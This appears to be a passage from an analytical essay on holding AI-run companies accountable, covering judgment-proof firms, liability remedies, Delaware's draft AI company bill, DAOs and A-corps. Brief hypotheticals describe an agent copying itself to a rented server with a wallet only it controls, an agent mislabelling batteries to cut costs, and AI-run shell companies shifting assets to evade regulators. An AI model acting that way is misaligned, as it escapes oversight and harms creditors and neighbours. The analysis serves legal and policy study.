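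In a hypothetical case, the gain is $1 million, the fine is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20%. The owners pay themselves the gain before anyone notices, so a court can't take it from the company.

| Assets a court could collect | Expected penalty | Does the fine deter? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $6 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| $3 million | $600,000 | No |
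| $300,000 | $60,000 | No |

The fine does not deter companies with less than $5 million in assets, which is the gain divided by the probability of detection. Raising it to $100 million would not deter the last two companies, because neither can pay the original $10 million. The fine would deter the third company if the chance of detection rose above one in three, but even certain detection would not deter the fourth, which would lose only $300,000.

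AI management could also change *p*. Complete activity logs would raise it if regulators could get them, but having fewer employees would lower it. In the earlier fraud example, cutting the number of people who knew from 50 to two reduced the chance of exposure from 78% to 6%. To outweigh a gain of $1 million, the collectable fine would have to rise from about $1.3 million to about $17 million.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the same difficulty for accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause ignores the part it can't pay, and so takes too little care. Suppose an AI-run warehouse has a 10% chance of a fire that would do $1 million of damage to its neighbours, and $30,000 of precautions would reduce the chance to 2%. The precautions prevent $80,000 of expected damage, so they are worth buying. A strictly liable company with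 $1 million in assets will buy them, but one with $200,000 won't, because they would reduce its expected liability payments by only $16,000 (8% of $200,000).

Shavell found that a negligence rule works somewhat better than strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing even if the fire happens. With $350,000 in assets, the company saves $28,000 by taking precautions under strict liability, which is less than they cost. Under negligence it saves $35,000, which is enough to justify them. With $200,000 in assets, it takes no precautions under either rule.

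A thinly capitalised AI business is easy to set up. If Luna's shop were a separate company with only the $60,000 that a reporter found left in its budget, a 20% chance of losing everything would be an expected loss of $12,000. The company wouldn't have to illegally underpay its staff by much to gain more than that.

### When nobody can go to prison

Prison can deter people even when a fine can't. Suppose a manager would earn a $50,000 bonus from the scheme and regards a prison sentence as equivalent to losing $1 million. With a 20% chance of detection and a one-in-three chance of prison after that, the expected loss is about $67,000. That is more than the bonus, so the manager refuses. This calculation doesn't depend on the company's assets. Managers who aren't prosecuted can still lose their jobs, as most of those blamed for false accounts did.

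An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. If it has to be replaced, its owner bears the cost, which is small. Prosecutors also lose some leverage. They often offer an employee a lighter sentence for testifying against a superior, but an agent has no sentence to reduce. The owner could still go to prison for ordering a fraud, but probably not for setting a profit goal that happened to lead to one.

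American law can already hold executives criminally liable without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he intended or knew of the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it and had failed to. His fine was $250, but penalties under this doctrine can be heavier. After salmonella in eggs made more than 1,900 people ill in 2010, the two men in charge of the egg company pleaded guilty, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld their three-month prison sentences.

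Extending this rule to AI-run firms would restore a personal risk that doesn't depend on the company's assets. The obvious danger is that owners would hire someone to take that risk for them, like the compliance officer who signs 2,000 decisions a day. *Park* gives some protection against this because defendants can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, an argument available to the officer but not to the owner who set the officer's workload. The doctrine now applies mainly to food, drugs and some environmental offences. Many lawyers object to imprisoning people who didn't know about the offence, and their objection would be stronger where even a diligent owner couldn't have predicted what the agents would do.

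### Four ways to put money behind the firm

A law could require an AI-run company to hold a minimum amount of capital. In the example of the $1 million gain, the company would need more than $5 million and would have to keep it available for as long as it operates. A rule that applies only when a company is founded achieves little. Germany requires €25,000 to set up an ordinary limited company, but the company can then spend it on stock and rent. Shavell has also pointed out that a minimum keeps out useful firms that have little capital. A $5 million minimum would rule out nearly every shop, and one low enough for shops to meet would not deter the larger frauds.

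Compulsory insurance spreads the cost. If an insurer can see whether the warehouse has taken its precautions, it will charge a careful company about $20,000 a year and a careless one $100,000, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The precautions cost $30,000 and cut the premium by $80,000, so even a company with almost no assets will buy them. If the insurer can't see the difference, it charges everybody the same and the precautions save the company nothing. Directors' insurance is a discouraging precedent, because Baker and Griffith found that insurers did little monitoring. Insurance also rarely pays for crimes or deliberate wrongdoing, so it is better suited to accidents such as fires than to fraud.

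AI adds a problem for insurers, who rely on most customers not making claims in the same year. Ten thousand firms running on one model could all make the same mistake in the same week. Some insurers are already wary, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If a legislature made insurance compulsory, firms might be unable to buy it.

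Another possibility is to make owners pay what the company can't. Until 1931 California held shareholders liable for their proportion of a company's debts, and in 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a similar rule everywhere for harm to outsiders. If the company in the table with $300,000 had an owner worth $20 million, the full fine could be collected and the expected penalty would return to $2 million. The rule could apply only to owners who control the agents' goals, which would spare people who hold a few shares through a pension fund. It fails if the controlling owner is anonymous or has little money, and an owner planning a fraud will try to stay anonymous or keep few assets in their own name. Of the four remedies, this one fits a firm like Andon Market best, because it costs an honest owner little and puts the risk on the person who takes the profit.

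Developers usually have the most money, and they can correct a fault everywhere at once. Suppose 10,000 shops run on one model, and each shop has a 1% chance per year that a flaw in the model causes $200,000 of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A $5 million repair that halved the risk would save $10 million in the first year, so a developer who had to pay for the harm would fund the repair. No single shop would, because its share of the saving is at most $1,000.

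But a developer doesn't choose what each shop asks the model to do. If the developer pays for all the harm, a shop with no assets has even less reason to be careful, and careful shops pay higher prices to cover the others. Some developers would also be out of reach, because a firm can run a free model from a foreign company, or one that somebody has altered so that it won't refuse requests. It makes more sense for developers to answer for faults in the model, and for owners to answer for the goals and limits they set. Courts would then have to decide which of the two had caused the harm, and current methods for finding the source of an agent's mistake are often wrong.

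### Agents without an owner

None of these remedies works on an agent that nobody owns. Lopez imagines one called Lucy, which moves funds into a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. He says nobody has yet documented such a system, though he thinks current technology would allow it.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard compare such agents to wolves. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their proposal to sort AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, a self-driving car is a pit bull, and a freely copied model with modest abilities is a fox. People regulated dangerous dogs through their owners but hunted wolves. The Hugging Face attack, which Farrar presents as one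 version of the wolf problem, was closer to a pit bull escaping through a gate its owner had left open, since everyone soon knew whose agents had carried it out.

The practical way to act against a true wolf is to target what it needs to run. Petrin thinks that courts can already reach assets under an AI's control through ordinary orders. A bank can freeze an account and a hosting company can shut down a server, but if only Lucy has the keys to a wallet, nobody else can hand over its contents.

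## Proposed laws for companies managed by AI

A company can rent a warehouse or sue a customer over an unpaid bill, but an AI agent that nobody owns would struggle to do either. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed letting AI run companies openly. By then, lawyers had been arguing for more than a decade about whether existing law already allowed software to run a company.

### Companies without members

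In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that software could control an American company that had no owners at all. He used the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange most of its affairs in a private operating agreement. His method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
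3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue if it has no members.
4. The person withdraws.

The program would then control a legal person. *Human Indignity* (2018) notes that this might not require anyone to change the law or persuade a court.

The third step is the weakest, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern interpreted the model statute that many states follow to let the operating agreement override this rule. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, replied that the statute's drafters never meant to allow memberless companies and that courts would not read it that way. The person can avoid this dispute by forming two LLCs, putting a program in charge of each, making each company the other's only member, and then withdrawing from both. Each company then has a member, but no human owns either.

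Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because the rules involve "human touches", according to GovTech. This is consistent with Bayern's method, in which a person starts the company and then leaves it.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) accepts Bayern's argument and finds it alarming. He expects companies without human controllers to do best at crime, where having nobody to arrest helps most. Such a company could move to another state or country within days. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and those that compete for registration fees have little reason to ask. The United States passed a law in 2021 to make companies report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

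### Organisations that run on code

Cryptocurrency developers tried another way of running a business without managers. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), people who hold digital tokens vote on proposals, and programs stored on a blockchain carry out those that pass. Many DAOs never registered as companies, so it was unclear whether anyone could sue them.

A court had to decide this in the Ooki DAO case. In 2021 the founders of a cryptocurrency trading platform handed control of it to the DAO's token holders. One founder said that when regulators asked them to comply, the founders could do nothing, because the community would have everything. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trades. The commission had no address for the legal papers, so it sent them through the help chat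 on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum.

Industry groups argued that a DAO was technology, which nobody could sue. That December a federal judge in California, William Orrick, ruled that Ooki DAO's token holders had formed an unincorporated association, which state law allows people to sue. The DAO had clearly received the court papers, because its members were discussing them in its forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and take down its website. The court held Ooki DAO liable but never got the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

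People who run an unregistered decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) may be personally liable, as partners in an ordinary business are. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that Lido DAO was a partnership and its large investors were partners. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands offer protection from this liability. Since 2021 Wyoming has let a DAO register as an LLC if it appoints an agent in the state to accept legal papers, and the state dissolves any registered DAO that does nothing for a year. The Marshall Islands passed its own DAO law in 2022.

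Quinn points out that Delaware's proposal differs from laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) because it would specifically let AI agents serve as managers. A DAO's program carries out a vote or a fixed rule, so somebody chose the result or wrote the rule. An AI manager may make choices that no member has considered.

### How Delaware came to draft a bill

The Delaware project began in June 2025, when the state's General Assembly passed *HJR 7* (2025). The resolution required the state's AI commission to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents, a trial in which selected firms operate under relaxed rules and closer supervision. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the main drafter of the resulting bill.

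Delaware also has money at stake. Spotlight Delaware reports that more than two million companies have their legal home there and pay over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a successful new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". That benefit might take a while to arrive, since 10,000 of the new companies, each paying the proposed tax of $1,000 a year, would bring in $10 million, about half of one per cent of what the state already collects from companies.

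### What the draft would allow

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would serve as its manager and conduct its business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and could sue and be sued in its own name. Its founding certificate would have to describe its business and disclose that an AI agent manages it.

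Each AIC would have one member. The draft's general rules let the member be a person or a Delaware company, but the sandbox rules allow only companies and similar entities. A human owner would therefore have to own the AIC through at least one other company or similar entity. The member could name an individual representative to receive legal papers and accept that Delaware courts could hear claims. The representative wouldn't have to understand or supervise the agent.

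The member would have to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means that it must pass five tests:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has enough capital for its type of business.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount of capital.
5. Its cash and similar assets are at least equal to that minimum.

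The secretary of state would set the minimum, which the draft doesn't specify. The fourth test is much stricter than Germany's €25,000 requirement, because it would apply for as long as the company operates. The AIC also couldn't pay profits to its owner if doing so would make it fail any of the tests.

An AIC in the sandbox could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines to exclude individuals. Andon Market, for example, could sell candles to a hotel but not to a passer-by. Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, when the trial ends, where to complain, and that Delaware doesn't endorse it.

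### What the AI is presumed to know

Section 81-103 of the draft deals with intention and knowledge, which prosecutors and fraud victims have trouble proving when no human was involved. It presumes that both the agent and its company know any fact that the agent has or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin proposed something similar.

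The rule about knowledge is very broad. A capable model could probably work out from a supplier's invoices that the supplier was close to bankruptcy, even if it never had a reason to try. The company would be presumed to know this, and a company with a better model would be presumed to know more. A court could soften the rule by letting the company show that the agent had never considered the question.

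Both presumptions would help more in civil cases than in criminal ones. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Prosecutors have to prove intent, and the jurors might have thought the defendant had to disprove it. A company charged with a crime could raise the same objection. A Delaware statute also can't change what prosecutors must prove under federal fraud or hacking laws.

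### A claim for $3 million

Suppose Quayside AIC arranges freight and storage for small manufacturers. Its only member is Quayside Holdings LLC, which one woman owns. The AIC has assets of $900,000, including $400,000 in cash, and debts of $300,000. If the secretary of state has set the minimum capital at $250,000, the AIC passes the fourth and fifth tests comfortably.

Quayside's agent stores a customer's used lithium batteries in an ordinary warehouse. It leaves the word "lithium" off the form because hazardous storage costs twice as much. The batteries catch fire and burn down the bakery next door. The baker, who loses $3 million, had never heard of Quayside and received none of the disclosures that a counterparty would get.

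She can easily find out whom to sue, because the founding certificate names the company, its member and an office that must accept legal papers. She can also demand the record of the booking, because the manager would have to document and sign every action. The agent is presumed to know that lithium batteries can burn, so Quayside would struggle to argue that the omission was innocent. But the presumption about intention could work against her, because liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured intended. Quayside's insurer might argue that the company is presumed to have intended the fire. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it.

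Quayside can't pay $3 million. If the baker shares its assets with the other creditors in proportion to what each is owed, she gets about $818,000. She must turn to Quayside Holdings for the rest, and the draft is inconsistent about Holdings' liability. Under the draft, membership alone doesn't make Holdings liable for the company's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". The draft also bars her from arguing that the AIC was only acting as its owner's agent or instrument, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised when it booked the storage.

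But another section requires the member to keep adding capital, without limit, so that the company continues to pass the tests, and it lets creditors enforce this duty. The baker's $3 million claim counts as a liability, so Quayside now needs assets of more than $3.55 million (the claim, $300,000 of older debts and the $250,000 minimum). Quayside Holdings would have to add at least $2.65 million, which would be enough to pay the baker in full.

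| How a court resolves the conflict | Assets available to creditors | What the baker receives |
|---|---|---|
| The liability shield prevails | $900,000 | About $818,000 |
| The duty to add capital prevails, and Quayside Holdings can pay | At least $3.55 million | $3 million |
| The duty to add capital prevails, but Quayside Holdings has only $100,000 | $1 million | About $909,000 |

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the bill is meant to protect owners as an ordinary LLC does, which favours the first row. If the duty to add capital prevailed, the liability shield would give careful owners little protection just when they wanted it. Quayside Holdings might also dissolve the AIC the morning after the fire. It could then argue that the rules for dissolved companies apply and cap its liability for some late claims at the amount it received in the winding-up.

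The case in the last row may be the most realistic. Applicants would have to prove that they are adequately capitalised themselves, but the draft defines that term only for AICs, and the continuing duty covers only the AIC's capital. The woman who owns Quayside Holdings would have the usual limited liability of an LLC owner.

The shield has two exceptions. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, and the draft counts a violation as willful if the person should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Storing batteries is within Quayside's purpose, so the baker would have to rely on the first exception. The presumptions cover only what the agent and the AIC know, so she would need evidence of what the member knew, such as an earlier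 mislabelled load that somebody at Quayside Holdings had seen.

### Records and supervision

The draft counts everything the agent receives or produces as a record, which would probably include its visible reasoning. The member would have to keep the trial's records for at least two years after it ends. But people can bring some claims against a dissolved AIC for up to three years after it publishes notice of its dissolution, so a claimant in the third year might find that the company had lawfully deleted the evidence. The draft also doesn't explicitly require a separate record from sub-agents that the manager starts.

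Records a company gives the state would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. Officials could share them with other regulators, auditors and grand juries, and use them in enforcement cases. A journalist couldn't request them, and the baker would have to get her evidence from Quayside itself, through the court. The exemption may make companies franker with the regulator, but outsiders would have to rely mostly on the state's own reports of a trial that is meant to show how AI-run companies behave.

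The secretary of state would have a lot of power over the sandbox. She or someone she chose would review applications and recommend decisions to a committee of ten voting members, which she would chair. She would appoint two of the ten, and the governor four. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law, and the agency responsible for a rule could refuse to waive it.

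She could also suspend a company immediately if she had reasonable grounds to think it was breaking the law or harming Delaware residents, and could order it dissolved. Every applicant would have to swear that it was technically able to shut down its agent. A creditor or the attorney general could separately ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting unlawfully.

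The supervisors would answer to hardly anyone. A company could appeal the secretary of state's decisions to the committee she chairs, but it could not appeal the committee's decisions to a court. Nobody could appeal a decision to admit a company. The state's chief justice or a designee would sit on the committee, even though the chief justice's court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery.

The owner would also face little supervision from inside the company. As the AIC's member, it would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, like a director. But only the member could sue in the AIC's name, so enforcing those duties would in practice require the member to sue itself.

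Each test could last 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30. The Act would expire 36 months after its enactment unless legislators extended it. If the sandbox started six months after enactment, as the draft allows, the Act would expire when the sandbox closed. At that point, the final report might not be due for another six months, and the duty to keep records would have two years left. The draft doesn't specify what would happen to either obligation, and legislators would need to settle this before passing the Act.

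### Where the proposals stand

No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that the bill cleared a legislative subcommittee, but the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), not the legislature, formed that subcommittee. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on it, expects legislators to consider the bill in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

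On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the proposal, as TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports. A congressional committee can't veto a state's company law, but Congress could override it with a federal law.

In June Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new category of "non-human" corporation. O'Connell (2026), in *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought*, asks whether people would notice any difference. A customer might well not notice, just as they might not notice that a firm's human chief executive approves whatever the AI suggests. The difference would be clearer to a supplier in Spain with an unpaid invoice, who would need to know whether anyone in Buenos Aires had to answer for the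 company and whether a court there could reach the owner's assets.

### The case for a new legal form

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the main case for the bill. It argues that AI agents will do business whatever legislators decide, and that a ban would drive them offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. It also argues that giving an agent a legal form creates a defendant with a name, capital and records, which makes the agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". Both authors have an interest in the outcome. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies.

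The argument is strong for a business that would otherwise use an ordinary LLC. Quayside could already let an agent book warehouses through an LLC, with no minimum capital, no duty to record every action, and no official able to suspend it overnight. The baker would probably be better off suing an AIC than an LLC. If a small trial shows that the capital rules don't work, legislators can change them before thousands of companies depend on them.

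But because the scheme is voluntary, it can trace only those who join, and someone who wants to hide a fraud will keep using an ordinary LLC or a company abroad. A committee will have approved the businesses in the trial, and they will know that the state is watching, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence about AI-run companies in general. The AIC would also have to offer owners something that an LLC doesn't, and the draft offers exemptions from state rules and firmer protection against liability for the agent's acts.

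Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, argued in June that no one is clearly accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong. That is truer of anonymous agents than of agents that companies use openly. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI. If a large company moved its agents into an AIC, the people they harmed might have less money to claim against than they do today.

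### Companies that AIs have a reason to protect

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company owned by people and run by AIs. Registration would provide thin identity by tying each agent's actions to a human owner.

The more ambitious part concerns thick identity, the question of which AIs share goals and so respond to a penalty as one. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents themselves, rather than officials, to sort millions of copies into separate agents, because an A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need. Suppose forty agents run an A-corp with $2 million, and one starts cheating suppliers for some purpose of its own. A court fines the company $500,000, which leaves the other 39 with less computing power for their goals, so they have a reason to shut the cheat out of the accounts and to be careful about which agents they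 let in. Over time the company would behave like a single actor, and a court could influence it through its assets without knowing how many copies were inside.

This is an elegant solution if agents have stable goals and want resources to pursue them. If they don't, a fine affects only the human owner, and the A-corp works much like an ordinary company with better registration. The agents also have to recognise a cheat, which is difficult if they share its blind spots. In Shen et al.'s experiment, teams of agents ignored colleagues' ethical objections, which is a reason to doubt that agents would police each other well. And the threat of losing an A-corp might not deter agents that could move to another with the same goals.

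Critics also worry that a successful A-corp, a group of AIs that reliably protects its resources from outsiders, may protect them from its owner too. Markovic notes that Salib and Goldstein have argued elsewhere that giving AI some rights could make people safer. They reason that an AI able to own property and make contracts would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. That may be true while people have something the AI wants to buy.

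### Machine corporations

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre want to prevent companies run only by AI, which they call "machine corporations". Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. They oppose almost all rights for AI, because rights give their holder freedom from control. At least four American states have banned legal personhood for AI, but these bans do little to prevent machine corporations, which would legally be ordinary companies.

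In Markovic's scenario, thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States and Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, no person faces prison, and the group files court challenges, moves any assets they could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold those assets.

Human fraudsters have used chains of shell companies for decades. Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors, but a lawyer has to trace each transfer first, which takes months, and software could make another in seconds. A thousand ordinary LLCs cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year to maintain, which the operators of a large fraud could afford.

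The objection is weaker against Delaware's draft. At the hypothetical minimum of $250,000 each, a thousand AICs would tie up $250 million, and the committee would have to approve each one. The draft forbids an AIC to own another AIC and dissolves one that has no member, which stops the simplest version of Bayern's ring. But it still allows an AIC to own an ordinary LLC that owns another AIC, so the committee would have to check who ultimately owns each applicant. An AIC might also move assets into ordinary subsidiaries. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario is therefore a better argument for changing the rules on ordinary and offshore companies than for rejecting the sandbox.

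Capital rules don't address another objection to AICs. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that companies have accumulated many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money to influence elections, and that an AI running a company could use them. An AIC could act only within its stated purpose, so Quayside would have to show how election spending related to freight. But an AIC founded to promote a cause could easily show that such spending served its purpose. One AIC would change little, because its owner could have spent the same money personally. If thousands of AICs each made their own political choices, however, their spending would be harder to trace to any person's views.

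Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also propose a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read, and more liability for developers whose agents are opaque. Readable reasoning would help a court, but it can leave out the real reasons for an agent's decision.

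### People paid to be responsible

Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The same problem arose in company law in the 1990s, when residents of Sark, a tiny island in the English Channel, earned fees by serving as directors of companies they knew almost nothing about. In 1999 an English court disqualified one man who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. If he had worked 2,000 hours a year, he could have spent about an hour and a half on each company.

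A machine corporation could hire a stand-in to be held responsible for decisions that person doesn't control. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in smaller companies, warns against leaving an employee "formally responsible but practically powerless". Punishing a paid stand-in is less unfair than punishing such an employee, because the stand-in chose the position and the employee usually didn't. But it achieves no more, since the stand-in can't explain the company's decisions and the company can hire another.

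Honest owners may also find real control difficult, since one person can't review everything that even one agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an agent can also create copies and sub-agents without registering them or recording what authority each one acts under. It would therefore make more sense to define control as the power to set the agents' goals and limits, see their records, and stop them and everything they have started. A regulator could test the power to stop them by asking for a shutdown without warning.

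A limit on how many companies one person may serve would stop the cheapest stand-in directors, but not someone who serves only one company and does nothing. Another remedy, used in British law, is to treat a person whose instructions the directors usually follow as a "shadow director", who owes many of the same duties. This works when a human instructs the stand-in, but if the instructions come from software, a court would have to look for whoever chose the software's goals or takes the profits.

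Legislators could presume that the person who ultimately receives most of the profits is in control, unless that person proves that somebody else is. Hiring a salaried stand-in would then not protect the real owner. Legislators could add this rule to the Delaware draft, which already requires a named member but doesn't make the human behind it answerable. The rule would fail when the owner is hidden behind foreign companies, or when a company has no human owner, like Bayern's. A country that adopted it would have to bar such companies from trading there, opening bank accounts or owning property. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to keep them out of the banks, but leave open how far one country may restrict companies formed in another.

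### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who answers | What is recorded | Who can stop the company | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC without members | The company, with no human behind it | No special requirement | A court | The company only |
| Registered DAO | The company, through its registered agent | Votes and payments on a blockchain | Token holders or a court | Normally the DAO only |
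| Delaware's AIC | The AIC, and its member in some cases | Every action by the AI manager, with records kept for two years after the trial | The member, the secretary of state, the sandbox committee or the Court of Chancery | The AIC, and possibly its member through the duty to add capital |
| A-corp of Arbel and colleagues | The A-corp, whose AIs have a reason to protect its assets | The link between each agent and a human owner | A court, by taking the assets that its AIs need | The A-corp |
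| Hoel and Aguirre's human control rule | An identifiable person with real control | A registered supervisor for each agent, and reasoning that people can read | The person in control, or regulators | The company and the responsible person, with more liability for developers of opaque agents |
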